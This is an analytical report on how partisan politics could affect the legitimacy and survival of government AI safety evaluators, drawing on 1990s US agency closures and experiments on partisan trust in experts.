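# Partisan Polarization and the Public Legitimacy of Government AI Safety Evaluators

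## What government AI evaluators do and what it means for one to be seen as partisan

A government AI evaluator is a public body that tests AI models for dangerous abilities or weaknesses, whether or not it can order anyone to act on the results. Britain and the United States announced the first two in November 2023, and Japan set up its own in February 2024. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) describes all three as technical government institutions that focus narrowly on the safety of advanced AI and have no regulatory powers. The European Union's AI Office, the main exception, runs similar tests but also regulates the EU's AI market.

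The US center is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. It began as the AI Safety Institute (AISI), became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and has been called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) since autumn 2026. "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI. The center's British counterpart was also first called the AI Safety Institute, and became the AI Security Institute in February 2025.

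Government AI evaluators judge products that a governing party may want to promote or restrain, and laypeople cannot check those judgments. People can therefore easily suspect the evaluators of serving one side, and that suspicion may exist whether or not it is correct.

### From access to advice

An evaluator first needs access to the model, which the US center gets through voluntary agreements with developers. By May 2026, when it announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models not yet known to the public, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers frequently provide versions with the safeguards reduced or removed. Asking an ordinary commercial model for help with a nerve agent mostly shows whether it refuses, so testers use these versions to find out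 how much the model knows.

Evaluators cannot test everything. The British AI Safety Institute (2024) acknowledged this in its early statement of method and said it chose models by estimated risk, based on the computing power used to train them and how accessible they would be.

The cheapest tests are sets of questions that software puts to the model and grades automatically. In one early British exercise with 101 microbiology questions, the accuracy of language models rose from about 5% to 60% between 2021 and 2023. In red-teaming, which is slower, human experts try to get harmful help from a model or break its safeguards. Agent tests give the model tools and a task with many steps, such as finding a "flag" that the testers have hidden in a target computer. Uplift studies compare people who have the model with people who have only existing tools, such as internet search, to see whether the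 model makes a novice more capable of harm.

*Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from the AI Security Institute, sorts these methods into tiers. Automated tests come first and take one to two weeks, including the report. A worrying result leads to one to two weeks of partly manual work, and another leads to several weeks of expert red-teaming and perhaps an uplift study. The institute warned against making strong claims from the automated tests alone.

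A private company can do part of this work. In October 2026, Scale AI, a firm that builds testing infrastructure, released a chemistry test under a partnership with the US center. Its 600 questions cover "dual-use" chemistry, meaning procedures that could serve a good or a bad purpose. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reported that Scale ran about 30 leading models on the test. The models were generally right about half the time, and the best was right about 67% of the time. They usually answered even when they recognized a question as possibly dual-use. The government chose the subject, and Scale's head of policy said the government must also analyze the results and make the policy decisions.

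Politics can enter through that choice of subject, before any testing begins. The British institute's early agenda included social bias. In one test, a model recommended becoming a diplomat 93% of the time to a teenager with affluent parents and an interest in French and History, and 13% of the time to a teenager with less affluent parents. The US center's task list, in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, covers "demonstrable risks" in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, and the study of hidden backdoors in adversaries' systems, but not social bias. An American reader might guess which party was behind each list, but would probably be wrong about the British one, which dates from Rishi Sunak's Conservative government.

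The evaluator then reports its results, mostly not to the public. Britain's AI Security Institute had tested over 30 models by the time it published its first public overview in December 2025. Until then, it had shared results primarily within government and with AI companies, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. The British government says in the institute's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) that companies use the findings to strengthen their safeguards, though this is the government's account of its own institute.

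The last and most loosely defined step is advice. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan gave CAISI seventeen assignments, which NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* groups under headings such as security research, voluntary standards and analysis of global AI competition. CAISI also convenes experts from across government to give feedback on national security testing. In Britain, advice can go directly to the prime minister. The AI Security Institute (2026) addressed a letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham on November 29, and his office published it the next day.

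### Why most of them can only persuade

In this sequence, neither the British nor the American evaluator decides whether a company may release a model. The British institute said at the start that it was not a regulator, that it did not aim to designate any system "safe", and that release decisions were not its responsibility. It later added that the science was too young for evaluations to work as certificates. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) calls the institute's work invaluable but points out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access before release, disclosure of incidents, or any action when the institute and a company disagree about a model's safety.

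An evaluator without legal powers therefore lives on company cooperation, yearly money and belief in its findings, and other people control all of them.

Developers can stop cooperating with an evaluator for reasons unrelated to the quality of its tests. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, note that the British institute relies on the goodwill of the leading developers. In September 2026 the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold their new models from the British testers until US authorities had tested them. According to Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, a senior US official justified this by saying that "they're American companies" and that the same policy applied to every new frontier model. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports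 that the administration had changed its position by October 11. Both articles rely on other newspapers' reporting, the second on a Telegraph story, and Kelly got no confirmation from the companies. But nobody disputes that the British institute had no legal power to insist on testing the models.

The US center gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story. The yearly vote on funding is separate from an authorization, a law that establishes a body and its duties. A body with an annual budget but no authorization has little protection if a new majority loses interest in it. In June 2026 the House Science Committee advanced a bill by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, to write the center into law and authorize its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal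 AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

Government evaluators need to be believed because outsiders cannot rerun their tests. The British institute keeps the details of its methods confidential to prevent anyone from manipulating the results, and it withholds findings that affect national security. A legislator who hears that a model gives real help with chemical weapons can only decide whether to trust the evaluator. The institute believes that outside evaluators will often have legitimacy because they are independent and have no conflicts of interest. That is a good argument against letting companies grade themselves, but it does much less to reassure someone who suspects the evaluator of working for the other political party.

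### Alignment, politicization and capture

Legitimacy here means the belief that a body has the right to judge and judges fairly, held even by people who dislike a particular finding. A developer gives much stronger evidence of this belief when it delays a release it badly wanted because it accepts an evaluator's result than when it praises the evaluator for clearing its model.

A government body has a partisan alignment when people see it as serving one party, whether or not its work is biased. Officials politicize a body when they use appointments, orders, money or publication rules to make its work serve political ends. Either can happen without the other. A careful and impartial laboratory may look partisan only because of which president founded it, and an official may soften a report without anyone outside noticing.

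Regulatory capture is a third problem, in which the industry under examination gets the examiner to serve its interests. Government AI evaluators don't regulate, but the same concern applies to them. Araujo and colleagues found critics raising it in 2024, when the first institutes' relationship with industry looked close enough to be productive but perhaps too close for impartiality. In November 2026, critics of the US center told the Associated Press both that the White House might be politicizing decisions about the center's work and that the center's findings might be altered or muted in deference to the tech industry.

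Both fears can apply to the same act, for instance if an administration suppresses a report to please a company it likes. But they should affect public opinion differently. Capture should bother people who distrust technology companies, and there are plenty of them in both parties. Partisan alignment should widen the party gap, which is the difference in percentage points between Republicans and Democrats on a poll question.

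Politicization is hard to separate from ordinary political direction. Elected governments set priorities for the agencies under them, and many people think they should. The Commons committee wrote that decisions about which risks society should accept must rest with a government accountable to Parliament, with researchers informing it. By that standard, the US center did nothing improper when it renegotiated its agreements with companies to reflect the commerce secretary's directives, a change NIST announced openly. Others want more distance from politics. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the Associated Press that the hope is to have "nonpartisan or bipartisan technocratic experts" making policy.

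A workable distinction is between directing what an evaluator examines and changing what it finds. An administration that tells its testers to study bioweapons before bias is setting priorities, and voters can punish it for that choice. It corrupts the measurement if it tells them to report a weaker result than they measured. Many other actions, such as dismissing a director or withholding a report, could be either, and outsiders usually cannot see the motive.

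An evaluator's durability and influence are both at stake. Durability means surviving a change of government, and it needs to be judged separately for the name, staff, mandate and function. The US center has lost its name twice and still tests models, so a single verdict of "survived" or "abolished" would miss most of what happened. Influence means that companies, legislators, other agencies and other countries act on the findings, which might not happen even if an evaluator kept its budget for decades.

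### Two causal stories

An evaluator could come to look partisan in two ways. Voters may divide first, with Republicans and Democrats coming to disagree about AI, experts or government itself, and politicians then follow their supporters by defending or attacking the evaluator. Or politicians may act first by renaming the evaluator, replacing its leaders or denouncing it, and voters who had no opinion then adopt their own side's view. Political scientists use the term "elite cue" for a signal from a known politician or party to supporters about what to think on an unfamiliar issue.

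*Polarization by Design* (2025), a theoretical paper, draws a similar contrast between its own approach and much existing research, which treats polarization as the outcome of deeper forces such as income distribution, identity, media markets and party strategy. The paper instead models polarization as a choice made by an elite that needs majority support. The elite can spend resources to shift public opinion before the majority decides, and whenever it does, division increases or stays the same. It does this because a divided public takes fewer resources to steer when circumstances change, not because it values division itself. Roughly, when the public is split almost evenly, a small shift in opinion can change which side has the majority. The paper contains no evidence about AI evaluators, and the research it departs from does not fully match the voters-first account, since party strategy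 is among the "deeper forces". The model does show that politicians could have reason to divide a public that was not divided before.

Polls can help show whether voters or politicians moved first. If voters did, a party gap on government testing should appear before politicians turned against the evaluator. If politicians did, the gap should be small beforehand and grow afterward, mainly among people who follow politics closely enough to notice the attacks. It might even reverse when the presidency changes hands. A split-ballot experiment, which randomly gives respondents different wordings of a question, can also help. If support shifts by party when the question names a president, some of the party gap is a reaction to the name.

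Timing alone will not show whether politicians' attacks on an evaluator cause a partisan gap in public opinion or respond to one. Politicians try to anticipate their voters, so an attack that comes before any visible gap may still be a response to one they expect. Politicians may also remake the evaluator without the public ever noticing.

### Three audiences

That possibility is a serious one because an evaluator's standing depends on three audiences who know very different amounts about it. Politicians control its money and mandate. The companies it tests control its access to models. The public controls neither directly, and can reach the evaluator only through elections and general pressure. All of them appear in the Associated Press account of the US center: a public anxious about out-of-control AI agents, members of Congress asking why the center had stopped publishing its reports,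 and OpenAI urging policymakers to give it more money and support. (A tested company lobbying for its tester's budget may respect the tester. It may also find the tester comfortable.)

An evaluator that most people have never heard of has no public reputation to lose, but it can still lose legitimacy with Congress and AI companies, which deal with it directly. A new majority in Congress may regard the evaluator as the previous president's project and cut its funding, even if no voter has complained. A developer that comes to believe officials will use its test results to reward friends or punish critics can send its next model later, or with the safeguards still on. The evaluator would then learn less, even though its agreement with the developer remained in force.

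## 1972 to 2000: expert agencies that lost one party's support, and what predicts survival

Republicans took control of both chambers of Congress in 1995, the House for the first time in forty years, after campaigning on the Contract with America, which promised smaller government. That year they closed a federal science body that few voters had heard of, and within two years of taking control they had also nearly closed another and folded a third into a larger agency. All three supplied technical advice or data and regulated nobody, so they resemble today's government AI evaluators more than a regulator such as the Environmental Protection Agency does.

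### The Office of Technology Assessment

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) for its own use through the Technology Assessment Act of 1972. Members disliked relying on the executive branch's technical judgments about projects it wanted to build. Twelve members sat on OTA's governing board, six from each chamber and six from each party. In its last year, OTA had 143 permanent staff and a budget of about $22 million. *The OTA Legacy*, which the office published, describes its work as deeper and more technical than that of Congress's other support bodies, the General Accounting Office (GAO), which mainly evaluated existing programs, and the Congressional Research Service, which answered members' questions quickly.

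OTA came into conflict with the Reagan administration despite its balanced board. In 1984 it published a paper by the physicist Ashton Carter, later a defense secretary, on President Reagan's plan to shoot down Soviet missiles from space. Carter concluded that a near-perfect defense was too remote a prospect to base policy on. The Pentagon wanted the paper withdrawn, but OTA refused. OTA was also skeptical of the program in its later reports.

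Republicans had another grievance besides missile defense. *Political Learning from Rare Events* (Carpenter and Lewis 2004) reports that many of them resented OTA's expansion into subjects such as health care, which they thought lay outside its original charter. The Democratic majority had allowed this expansion. Committee chairs could request studies, and until 1995 every House committee chair in OTA's history was a Democrat. So even though OTA's board had equal numbers from each party, it could approve a list of studies that mostly interested Democrats.

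The new majority wanted to start its spending cuts with Congress itself, and its leaders proposed ending OTA's funding. Some Republicans objected, and Amo Houghton of New York led an effort to save the office. The House voted narrowly to keep a smaller version, but the final spending bill left it out. OTA closed on September 29, 1995.

Congress stopped funding OTA but never repealed the 1972 act, so the office still exists in law, without any staff. The Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* (2020) dates Congress's efforts to build up technology assessment inside GAO to 2002. When the National Academy of Public Administration later studied Congress's need for technical advice, it did not evaluate bringing OTA back, because GAO was already doing similar work. The Ash Center's *Science, Technology, and Democracy* (2024), which argues for a successor, calls OTA's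 advice authoritative and nonpartisan. Even if that is right, Congress took seven years to begin replacing the work, and by then the staff who had done it had long since left.

### The Agency for Health Care Policy and Research

A 1989 budget law turned a small federal research center into the Agency for Health Care Policy and Research (AHCPR). Its job was to find out which treatments work for ordinary patients and write guidelines for doctors. From 1990 it paid research teams to study why doctors in different places treated the same condition differently, according to a timeline by its successor, AHRQ. Gray, Gusmano and Collins (2003) note in *AHCPR and the changing politics of health services research* that the agency began with little opposition. By 1995 it had a budget of about $160 million.

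In December 1994 the agency issued a guideline advising that most patients with acute low back pain get better within weeks without surgery. Researchers it funded had also reviewed studies of spinal fusion, an operation that joins vertebrae, and found little evidence that it helped. Back surgeons were furious, and a group founded by one of them lobbied Congress to end the agency's funding. A company that made screws for the operation sued to stop the guideline. The new leaders of Congress already associated the agency with President Clinton's failed health plan when these complaints reached them.

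The agency had weaknesses that its opponents could point to. GAO (1995) told Congress that primary care doctors were not widely using the earliest guidelines, though it added that this might change as the guidelines became better known. AHCPR was already planning to make its guidelines more timely and easier to read.

House Republicans' budget plan for 1996 would have eliminated the agency. It survived with about $125 million, a cut of roughly a fifth. The trade magazine Managed Care later overstated the loss, writing that Congress had "slashed in half" the budget. In 1996 the agency stopped writing guidelines and instead paid outside centers to review the evidence, leaving medical societies and insurers to draw their own recommendations from the reviews.

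In 1999 Congress renamed the Agency for Health Care Policy and Research the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), dropping the word "policy". Republicans still controlled both chambers, and Bill Frist, a Republican surgeon, sponsored the Senate bill. By then much of the health industry had come to support the agency. An official of the Health Insurance Association of America told Managed Care (1999) that her association had been "very supportive" of it. AHRQ said the law strengthened its core mission without changing it, and reported that Congress gave it $205 million for fiscal year 2000. Two years later it had almost $299 million and a staff of 282.

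That account of an unchanged mission omits that AHRQ gave up producing guidelines, its most direct way of telling a profession what to do. The agency kept its research function and most of its mandate, and it ended up larger than before the attack.

### The National Biological Survey

The National Biological Survey had no founding law. Bruce Babbitt, President Clinton's interior secretary, assembled it from research staff already in his department. It opened on November 11, 1993, with functions from seven bureaus, including the Fish and Wildlife Service and the National Park Service, according to CounselStack's *National Biological Service*, a copy of an official description. It had a budget of more than $160 million a year and well over a thousand employees. Babbitt had also asked for a statute. House committees held a hearing on the bill in July 1993, and the House passed an amended version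 that autumn, but the Senate never passed it.

The survey met opposition before it had produced any findings. Landowners feared that its biologists would discover endangered species on private land, leading to restrictions on how the land could be used. Their allies in the House, including conservative Democrats, amended the bill to require an owner's written permission and to bar the use of volunteers. Kreeger, in *Observers Laud Research Council Report On Scheme To Restructure Science At U.S*, reported that other critics had questioned the wisdom of creating the survey and that a favorable review by the National Research Council might not satisfy them.

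In early 1995 the Interior Department renamed the National Biological Survey the National Biological Service, dropping a word that suggested government biologists counting species on private land. In its report for that year, the agency stressed that it did not regulate land and took no advocacy positions that might compromise its objectivity.

*The Politics of Agency Termination* (Lewis 2002) describes how the Republican majority that took control of Congress in 1995 targeted three science agencies in the Interior Department. It eliminated the Bureau of Mines, along with its personnel and most of its work. The National Biological Service lost its independence, but most of its people and functions moved to the third agency, the US Geological Survey, which continued to operate as it had since 1879.

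The move took effect in October 1996. The LTER Network, a group of ecological research sites, reported at the time that the biologists became the Geological Survey's Biological Resources Division and kept their 16 science centers. Their budget fell to about $137 million, and the spending law barred new surveys on private property without the owner's written permission. Landowners had failed to get that requirement in 1993, when the bill died, but got it through the budget. A Geological Survey chronology traces the biologists' work to an office for the study of birds that opened in the Agriculture Department in 1885.

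### Two new names

Agencies used renaming as a survival tactic long before AI, with one apparent success and one failure. The biological agency changed its name but kept the same job and political patron, and it lost its independence within two years. AHCPR first gave up its most provocative work, then spent three years winning over the health industry before Congress renamed it by statute. The new name probably explains little of its recovery.

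Research on a larger group of agencies offers some support for this reading. *Does organizational adaptation really matter?* (Boin, Kofman and colleagues, 2016) followed 142 independent US federal agencies from 1933 to 2011, 74 of which no longer existed by the end. The study used the official government manual to date every purpose that an agency added to or removed from its stated mission, and compared those dates with the dates of new legislation affecting the agency. Agencies that changed their mission before Congress had acted were more likely to close. Keeping the same mission did not clearly help, and changing it in response to new legislation appeared safest.

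The study measured missions, not names. Agencies may also rewrite their missions because they already sense danger, in which case the threat would have caused the change. Still, the study offers no evidence that an agency can appease its critics by redefining itself in advance.

### How often agencies close, and what raises the risk

Lewis found that 251 of 426 federal agencies created between 1946 and 1997 had closed by the end of 1997, which is 59% (the article prints 62%). Political scientists used to think that government agencies almost never died. The list, taken from the government manual, includes both large and obscure agencies but excludes purely advisory commissions and research institutes.

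Lewis's data count an agency as dead if its name, location and functions all changed, even if its staff and some of its work continued. An agency that only changed its name, or moved whole to another department, counts as alive. *Do Adaptation and Selection Affect the Survival of Public Organizations?*, an early draft of the Boin study by Kuipers, van Witteloostuijn and colleagues, warns that such rules may exaggerate mortality. The biological agency counts as dead under these rules, though most of its scientists kept their jobs.

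Lewis then used a Cox model, which estimates how much each circumstance multiplies an agency's yearly risk of closure without assuming how that risk changes with age. A president from a different party than the one in office when the agency was created raised the risk by about 67%. Having one party control both the presidency and Congress roughly doubled the risk, because an agency then has fewer defenders with the power to block its closure. Agencies created by statute had about half the risk of those created by the executive branch alone.

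An agency faces the most risk when the party that founded it loses both the House and the presidency and the other party gains unified control. Multiplying Lewis's published effects, as this kind of model requires, puts the risk at nearly five times that of an agency under divided government whose founding party still holds both the House and the presidency. Lewis adds the percentage effects instead and reports a 236% increase.

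Politicians had closed expert agencies this way well before 1995. In 1953, the Eisenhower administration's new agriculture secretary closed the Bureau of Agricultural Economics and moved its functions elsewhere. The bureau's cotton price predictions had angered members of Congress, and its survey of a Mississippi community had angered Southern conservatives because it touched on race. Democrats have closed agencies too. Lewis lists several that disappeared under President Clinton.

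Congress can try to protect an agency from future presidents. Lewis (2004), in *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management*, tested five ways of doing so on nearly the same data:

- creating the agency by statute
- excluding it from the president's power to reorganize the government
- exempting it from White House budget review
- giving its leaders fixed terms
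- limiting how many of them may come from one party

All five features were associated with longer survival. An agency exempt from White House budget review had close to a 60% chance of lasting fifty years, compared with 20% for other agencies. Limits on party membership more than doubled the chance. Fixed terms raised it less, from about 25% to 35%, and had the weakest evidence of the five.

Lewis believes these agencies last because their policies stay close to what the middle of Congress wants, while the policies of ordinary agencies change with each president. He assumes this without measuring it, because no common scale exists for the policies of hundreds of agencies. Congress may also give the best protection to agencies that were already popular. Lewis controls for the politics at each agency's founding, which reduces this problem but can't eliminate it.

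This study includes OTA among the agencies exempt from White House budget review, which generally lasted much longer than others. OTA was part of Congress and so outside the president's control. But Congress also supplied its whole budget, and nothing in OTA's design protected it when the majority there changed in 1994. An agency's protection from presidents is therefore a poor guide to how it will fare when the threat comes from Congress.

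An agency's risk of being closed also depends on its age. Carpenter and Lewis proposed that this risk rises and then falls, whereas the traditional view was that it falls every year as agencies gain supporters. In their account, politicians wait because they cannot judge a new agency until something goes wrong, which happens rarely, and because closing one is expensive and hard to undo. The risk should therefore start low, climb as failures and disputes come to light, and then fall because the agencies still standing have mostly proved acceptable.

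Data on 398 agencies, excluding those meant to be temporary, broadly fit this. Risk rose after the first year and later declined. The timing of the peak is much less certain: the paper's abstract gives five years, its conclusion gives twelve, and one of its models cannot distinguish the second year from the fifth. AHCPR was about six years old when the House tried to eliminate it, and the biological agency lasted less than three years. OTA was 23 years old but had never faced a Republican House before.

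These figures describe the United States. Lewis points out that a new majority can change the law more easily in a two-party parliamentary system, so a statute probably protects an agency less there. Greasley and Hanretty (2016), who examined British agencies from 1985 to 2008, argue that earlier research had not properly tested its ideas in such systems. *Agency Problems and the Politics of Administrative Reorganization*, which follows all of Sweden's executive agencies from 1960 to 2014, argues that governments often reorganize agencies to undo protections their predecessors left.

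### The odds for a new agency: a worked example

Carpenter and Lewis publish one model in enough detail to calculate an agency's chances of survival year by year. Suppose a department under a Democratic president creates an agency by its own order in the last year of a presidential term, while Republicans hold the House. The US center began in much the same way. Suppose Republicans then win the presidency and both chambers of Congress. The model gives the chance that this agency, having survived its first year, also survives the next four.

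The calculation assumes peace, 6% unemployment, no separate line for the agency in the federal budget, and the period's average deficit of $123 billion in 1995 dollars. Each circumstance has a number in the model, and these numbers add up to a score, *x*. The chance of closure in that year is 1 / (1 + e^−*x*).

Before the change of party, the score is:

−4.92 (constant) − 0.37 (deficit) + 1.20 (unemployment) − 0.35 (creation by departmental order) + 0.52 (Republican House) = −3.92

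The election adds 0.66 for a president of the other party, 0.54 for unified government and 0.57 for a Republican president, or 1.77 in all. The agency being in its second year adds 0.71, bringing the total to −1.44, which means a 19% chance of closure that year. The same calculation gives 15%, 16% and 18% for the next three years. The chance of surviving all four is 0.81 × 0.85 × 0.84 × 0.82, or about 47%.

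The table compares this with an agency that has a statute and with a future in which Democrats keep the presidency and Republicans keep the House.

| How the agency began | Democrats keep the presidency | Republicans win unified control |
|---|---|---|
| By departmental order | 87% | 47% |
| By statute | 93% | 68% |

A statute adds about 20 percentage points to the agency's chance of survival when power changes hands, but only 6 when it doesn't. The chance also depends on which party takes over. If a Republican president's department had founded the agency under a Democratic House, and Democrats had then won unified control, its chance without a statute would be about 77%. In these data, agencies faced a higher risk under Republican presidents, regardless of who had created them. So some of the fall to 47% reflects a preference for smaller government rather than hostility to the agency's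 founders.

These numbers are not a forecast. The 47% could be anything from about 29% to 65%, based on the published margins of error for the three election terms and treating the three as independent. The agencies date from 1946 to 1997, when the parties were less polarized and deficits were far smaller than today. Survival here means survival as an organization, so an agency can count as surviving even if it lost its leaders, its independence and its most useful work.

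### Budget cuts, angry professions or partisanship?

Some observers explain the fates of these agencies with little reference to partisanship. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Congress Needs the Office of Technology Assessment to Keep up with Science* attributes the end of OTA to the Contract with America's effort to cut spending. For AHCPR, the obvious explanation is opposition from back surgeons.

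Saving money does not explain agency closures well in general. Carpenter and Lewis found that agencies were *less* likely to close when deficits were high, although politicians nearly always give savings as the reason for closing one. Closing an agency costs money at first, in severance pay and in moving its duties elsewhere, and the duties usually continue. The deficit finding weakened when they accounted for the number of new agencies created each year, and it was no longer statistically significant in one of their three models, but nothing in their data suggests that deficits make closure more likely.

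Cost cutting explains more about OTA than about most agencies. Republican leaders had promised to shrink Congress's own operations, and they cut GAO's budget by about a quarter over two years. But they kept GAO and eliminated OTA, even though saving $22 million from a federal budget of about $1.5 trillion had only symbolic value. The resentment over missile defense and health care is one possible reason. Partisanship wasn't the full explanation, since Republicans who had worked closely with OTA were among those who fought to keep it. The office seems to have lost the support of the party's leaders and new members while keeping the respect of many Republicans who used its reports.

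AHCPR fits the partisan explanation least well. The surgeons who opposed it had a professional and financial interest in its back-pain guideline, whichever party held the majority. Republicans nearly closed the agency but reauthorized it four years later, once it had left guidelines to others and the health industry wanted it to continue. Its Democratic origins had not changed, which suggests they were not the main objection. The 1994 election probably mattered because it gave the surgeons a receptive audience.

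The closure of the National Biological Survey is much harder to explain without partisanship. Landowners' fears were real, and some Democrats shared them, but the House had already addressed those fears in 1993 by requiring written permission from landowners. Congress eventually imposed that rule and could have done so without closing the agency. It kept paying for most of the science but eliminated the separate organization, which a Democratic secretary had created on his own authority. The staff moved to the Geological Survey, which Republicans had also wanted to eliminate.

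In all three cases, the people who turned against the agency were legislators and organized groups. They did not need voters to know about the agency, and few voters would have recognized its name.

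## 2016 to 2026: how trust in expert agencies came to follow the party in power

Unlike the agencies that Congress closed or cut in the 1990s, which had almost no public reputation, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) is widely known. In 2020, 85% of Americans and 90% of Republicans trusted it as a source on the coronavirus, according to KFF, a health policy research organization. By January 2026, less than half of the public trusted it on vaccines, and both parties' opinions had shifted as control of the government changed. Experiments help explain such shifts because researchers can vary an expert's apparent politics while keeping the science the same.

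### Experts who take sides

*Nature*, a prestigious scientific journal, endorsed Joe Biden for president in October 2020. *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19* (Zhang, 2023) describes an experiment run the following summer with 4,260 Americans. Half were told about the endorsement, and the other half were shown news of the journal's redesign. Among Trump supporters, learning of the endorsement lowered trust that *Nature* was well informed by 0.85 standard deviations, a large effect by social science conventions, and trust in its impartiality by 0.63. Biden supporters' trust that the journal was well informed rose by 0.11, while their trust in its impartiality did not clearly change.

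Zhang then offered all participants articles about how well vaccines worked against new COVID variants, from *Nature*, the Mayo Clinic or news websites. The Delta variant was surging at the time, so people had good reason to want the information. Of the Trump supporters who had not heard about the endorsement, 37% asked for the *Nature* article. Hearing about it cut that share by 14 percentage points, or 38%. It also slightly lowered Trump supporters' trust in American scientists generally. The endorsement barely changed anyone's opinion of how Biden and Trump would handle the pandemic.

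Zhang connects the result to motivated reasoning, the tendency to reject information that contradicts one's deeply held beliefs. A more charitable explanation is that people who are unsure how reliable a source is judge it by how well its statements fit what they already think. A Trump supporter would then take the editors' preference for Biden as evidence that they are less reliable. The data give this explanation some support, because Trump supporters who had thought an endorsement very unlikely lost two to three times as much trust as those who were already certain of one. If the endorsement had merely reminded them of politics, it should have affected both groups equally. The experiment measured reactions only once, so the loss of trust may have been brief.

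Individual scientists also lose credibility when they take political sides. In *Politicized Scientists*, Alabrese, Capozza and Garg (2024) showed 1,700 Americans made-up profiles of academics, with political views taken from real tweets. On average, people rated strongly Republican scientists 39% less credible than neutral ones, and strongly Democratic scientists 11% less credible. The penalties were 9% for moderately Republican scientists and 7% for moderately Democratic ones. A second sample of 2,000 people gave similar results. Democrats trusted neutral and Democratic scientists about equally but rated Republican ones lower. Republicans generally preferred moderately Republican scientists.

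In another test, economists could lose credibility with part of the audience by sharing research on a politically charged subject, even without revealing their party. This is a problem for a government AI evaluator, which has to choose what to test. However, Zhang cites an earlier experiment by Kotcher and colleagues in which climate scientists lost little or no credibility by advocating policies, and suggests that telling people how to vote is riskier.

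### Experts who work for a president

Government scientists who endorse no one still work under a president they cannot choose. Burnitt, Gars and Stalinski (2025), in *Politics of Food*, found a real case in which administrations of both parties defended the same decision. Under Trump, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) approved spraying citrus crops with antibiotics to fight a plant disease, and under Biden it defended the practice using the same scientific evidence.

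The researchers recruited 5,566 Democrats. They told some that Trump's EPA considered the spraying safe and others that Biden's EPA did, and gave both groups the same scientific arguments. Support for keeping the practice legal was 28.6% in the Biden group and 21.1% in the Trump group. People in the Trump group also trusted the EPA's scientific evaluation less and gave more of a $1 bonus to an organization that opposed the spraying (39%, compared with 34%).

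Three days later, the researchers invited the same people to a seemingly unrelated survey about groceries and measured how much they would pay for an $8 orange juice gift card. The Trump group valued it at $1.69 and the Biden group at $1.61, not a meaningful difference. People may tell a pollster that they distrust an agency and still behave as though the products it regulates are safe.

Replacing "EPA" with "the relevant regulatory agency" did not change the results, so the EPA's own reputation probably did not explain them. However, the experiment included no Republicans, because the recruitment platform had too few. Democrats might also react more strongly to Trump than to another Republican president.

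Television coverage of agencies' regulations often reminds viewers which administration is in charge. Burnitt and colleagues searched news transcripts from 2009 to 2024 for mentions of agencies' regulations, and in 37% of those mentions someone also named the presidential administration within the same 15 seconds. The figure was 34% even for agencies that are legally independent of the president.

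How a president chooses an agency's leaders also affects trust, though the evidence is thinner. In an experiment on trust in government generally, Hollibaugh (2016), in *Presidential Appointments and Public Trust*, found that trust was higher among people who saw nominees as competent and lower when nominees were campaign fundraisers. Binder, Couture and Smit (2025), in *Partisan Trust in the Federal Reserve*, studied trust in a single agency, the US central bank, among 3,145 people in January 2025. Some read that the Senate had approved recent nominees to the Federal Reserve's board on increasingly partisan lines, which reduced their trust in the Fed by slightly more than a third of the usual difference between Democrats and independents.

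Binder and colleagues told another group that Trump had appointed the Fed's chair, Jerome Powell, and that Biden had reappointed him. They expected this evidence of bipartisan support to reassure people. It had no effect on trust, but it made Democrats think the Fed was less independent, perhaps because they had not known that Trump first chose Powell.

Feinstein (2024) found in a set of experiments that using expertise increased agencies' legitimacy, but presidential involvement had no consistent effect. These results are consistent with the citrus experiment if people object to a president of the other party directing agencies, rather than to any president doing so. Feinstein also found that people understand legitimacy as a distinct concept, whereas most of the other experiments measured only trust. For example, someone might distrust an EPA finding but still accept the agency's right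 to make it.

### Do people simply follow their leaders?

A YouGov poll described in NBCLX's *Dems, Republicans Share Similar Views of U.S. Inflation Czar* came close to directly testing the effect of elite cues. Democrats and Republicans had similar views on whether Biden should have reappointed Powell until the pollsters mentioned that Trump had first appointed him. Their views then diverged, although they had learned nothing about Powell's work.

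In *Trump has polarized how the public views politicization*, the public administration scholar Moynihan sees the same process on a larger scale. Until recently, Moynihan writes, the vast majority of Americans preferred a nonpartisan civil service, including those skeptical of government. Most still do, but since Trump made attacks on the bureaucracy central to his politics, a growing number of people, mostly Republicans, think politicians should be able to purge public employees for any reason.

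Cues do not always work, however. Trump repeatedly criticized the Fed and Powell on Twitter in 2019, which should have reduced Republicans' trust if they were following his lead. Binder and colleagues found no sign of such a drop in two national surveys. Perhaps few Republicans noticed the criticism, or perhaps they still thought of the Fed as part of a government run by their own party.

### The Federal Reserve, a partial counterexample

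Gallup has asked about confidence in the Fed's chair every April since 2001. In every year through 2023, confidence was highest among supporters of the president's party. Binder and colleagues' published estimates for the two parties, which account for age, sex, education and income, differ by about 16 percentage points before 2009, 20 points from 2009 to 2019 and 31 points from 2020. This pattern held even though Fed governors serve 14-year terms and the Fed controls its own budget.

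In January 2025, however, Republicans did not overtake Democrats in trust in the Fed when Trump took office. Republicans rated their trust at 4.1 out of 10 just before the inauguration and 4.3 just after it, compared with 4.7 and 5.0 for Democrats. Binder and colleagues suggest that the inflation of 2021 may have done lasting damage to Republicans' trust, or that Republicans had become more skeptical of technical experts whoever was president. The second set of ratings also came very early in the new administration.

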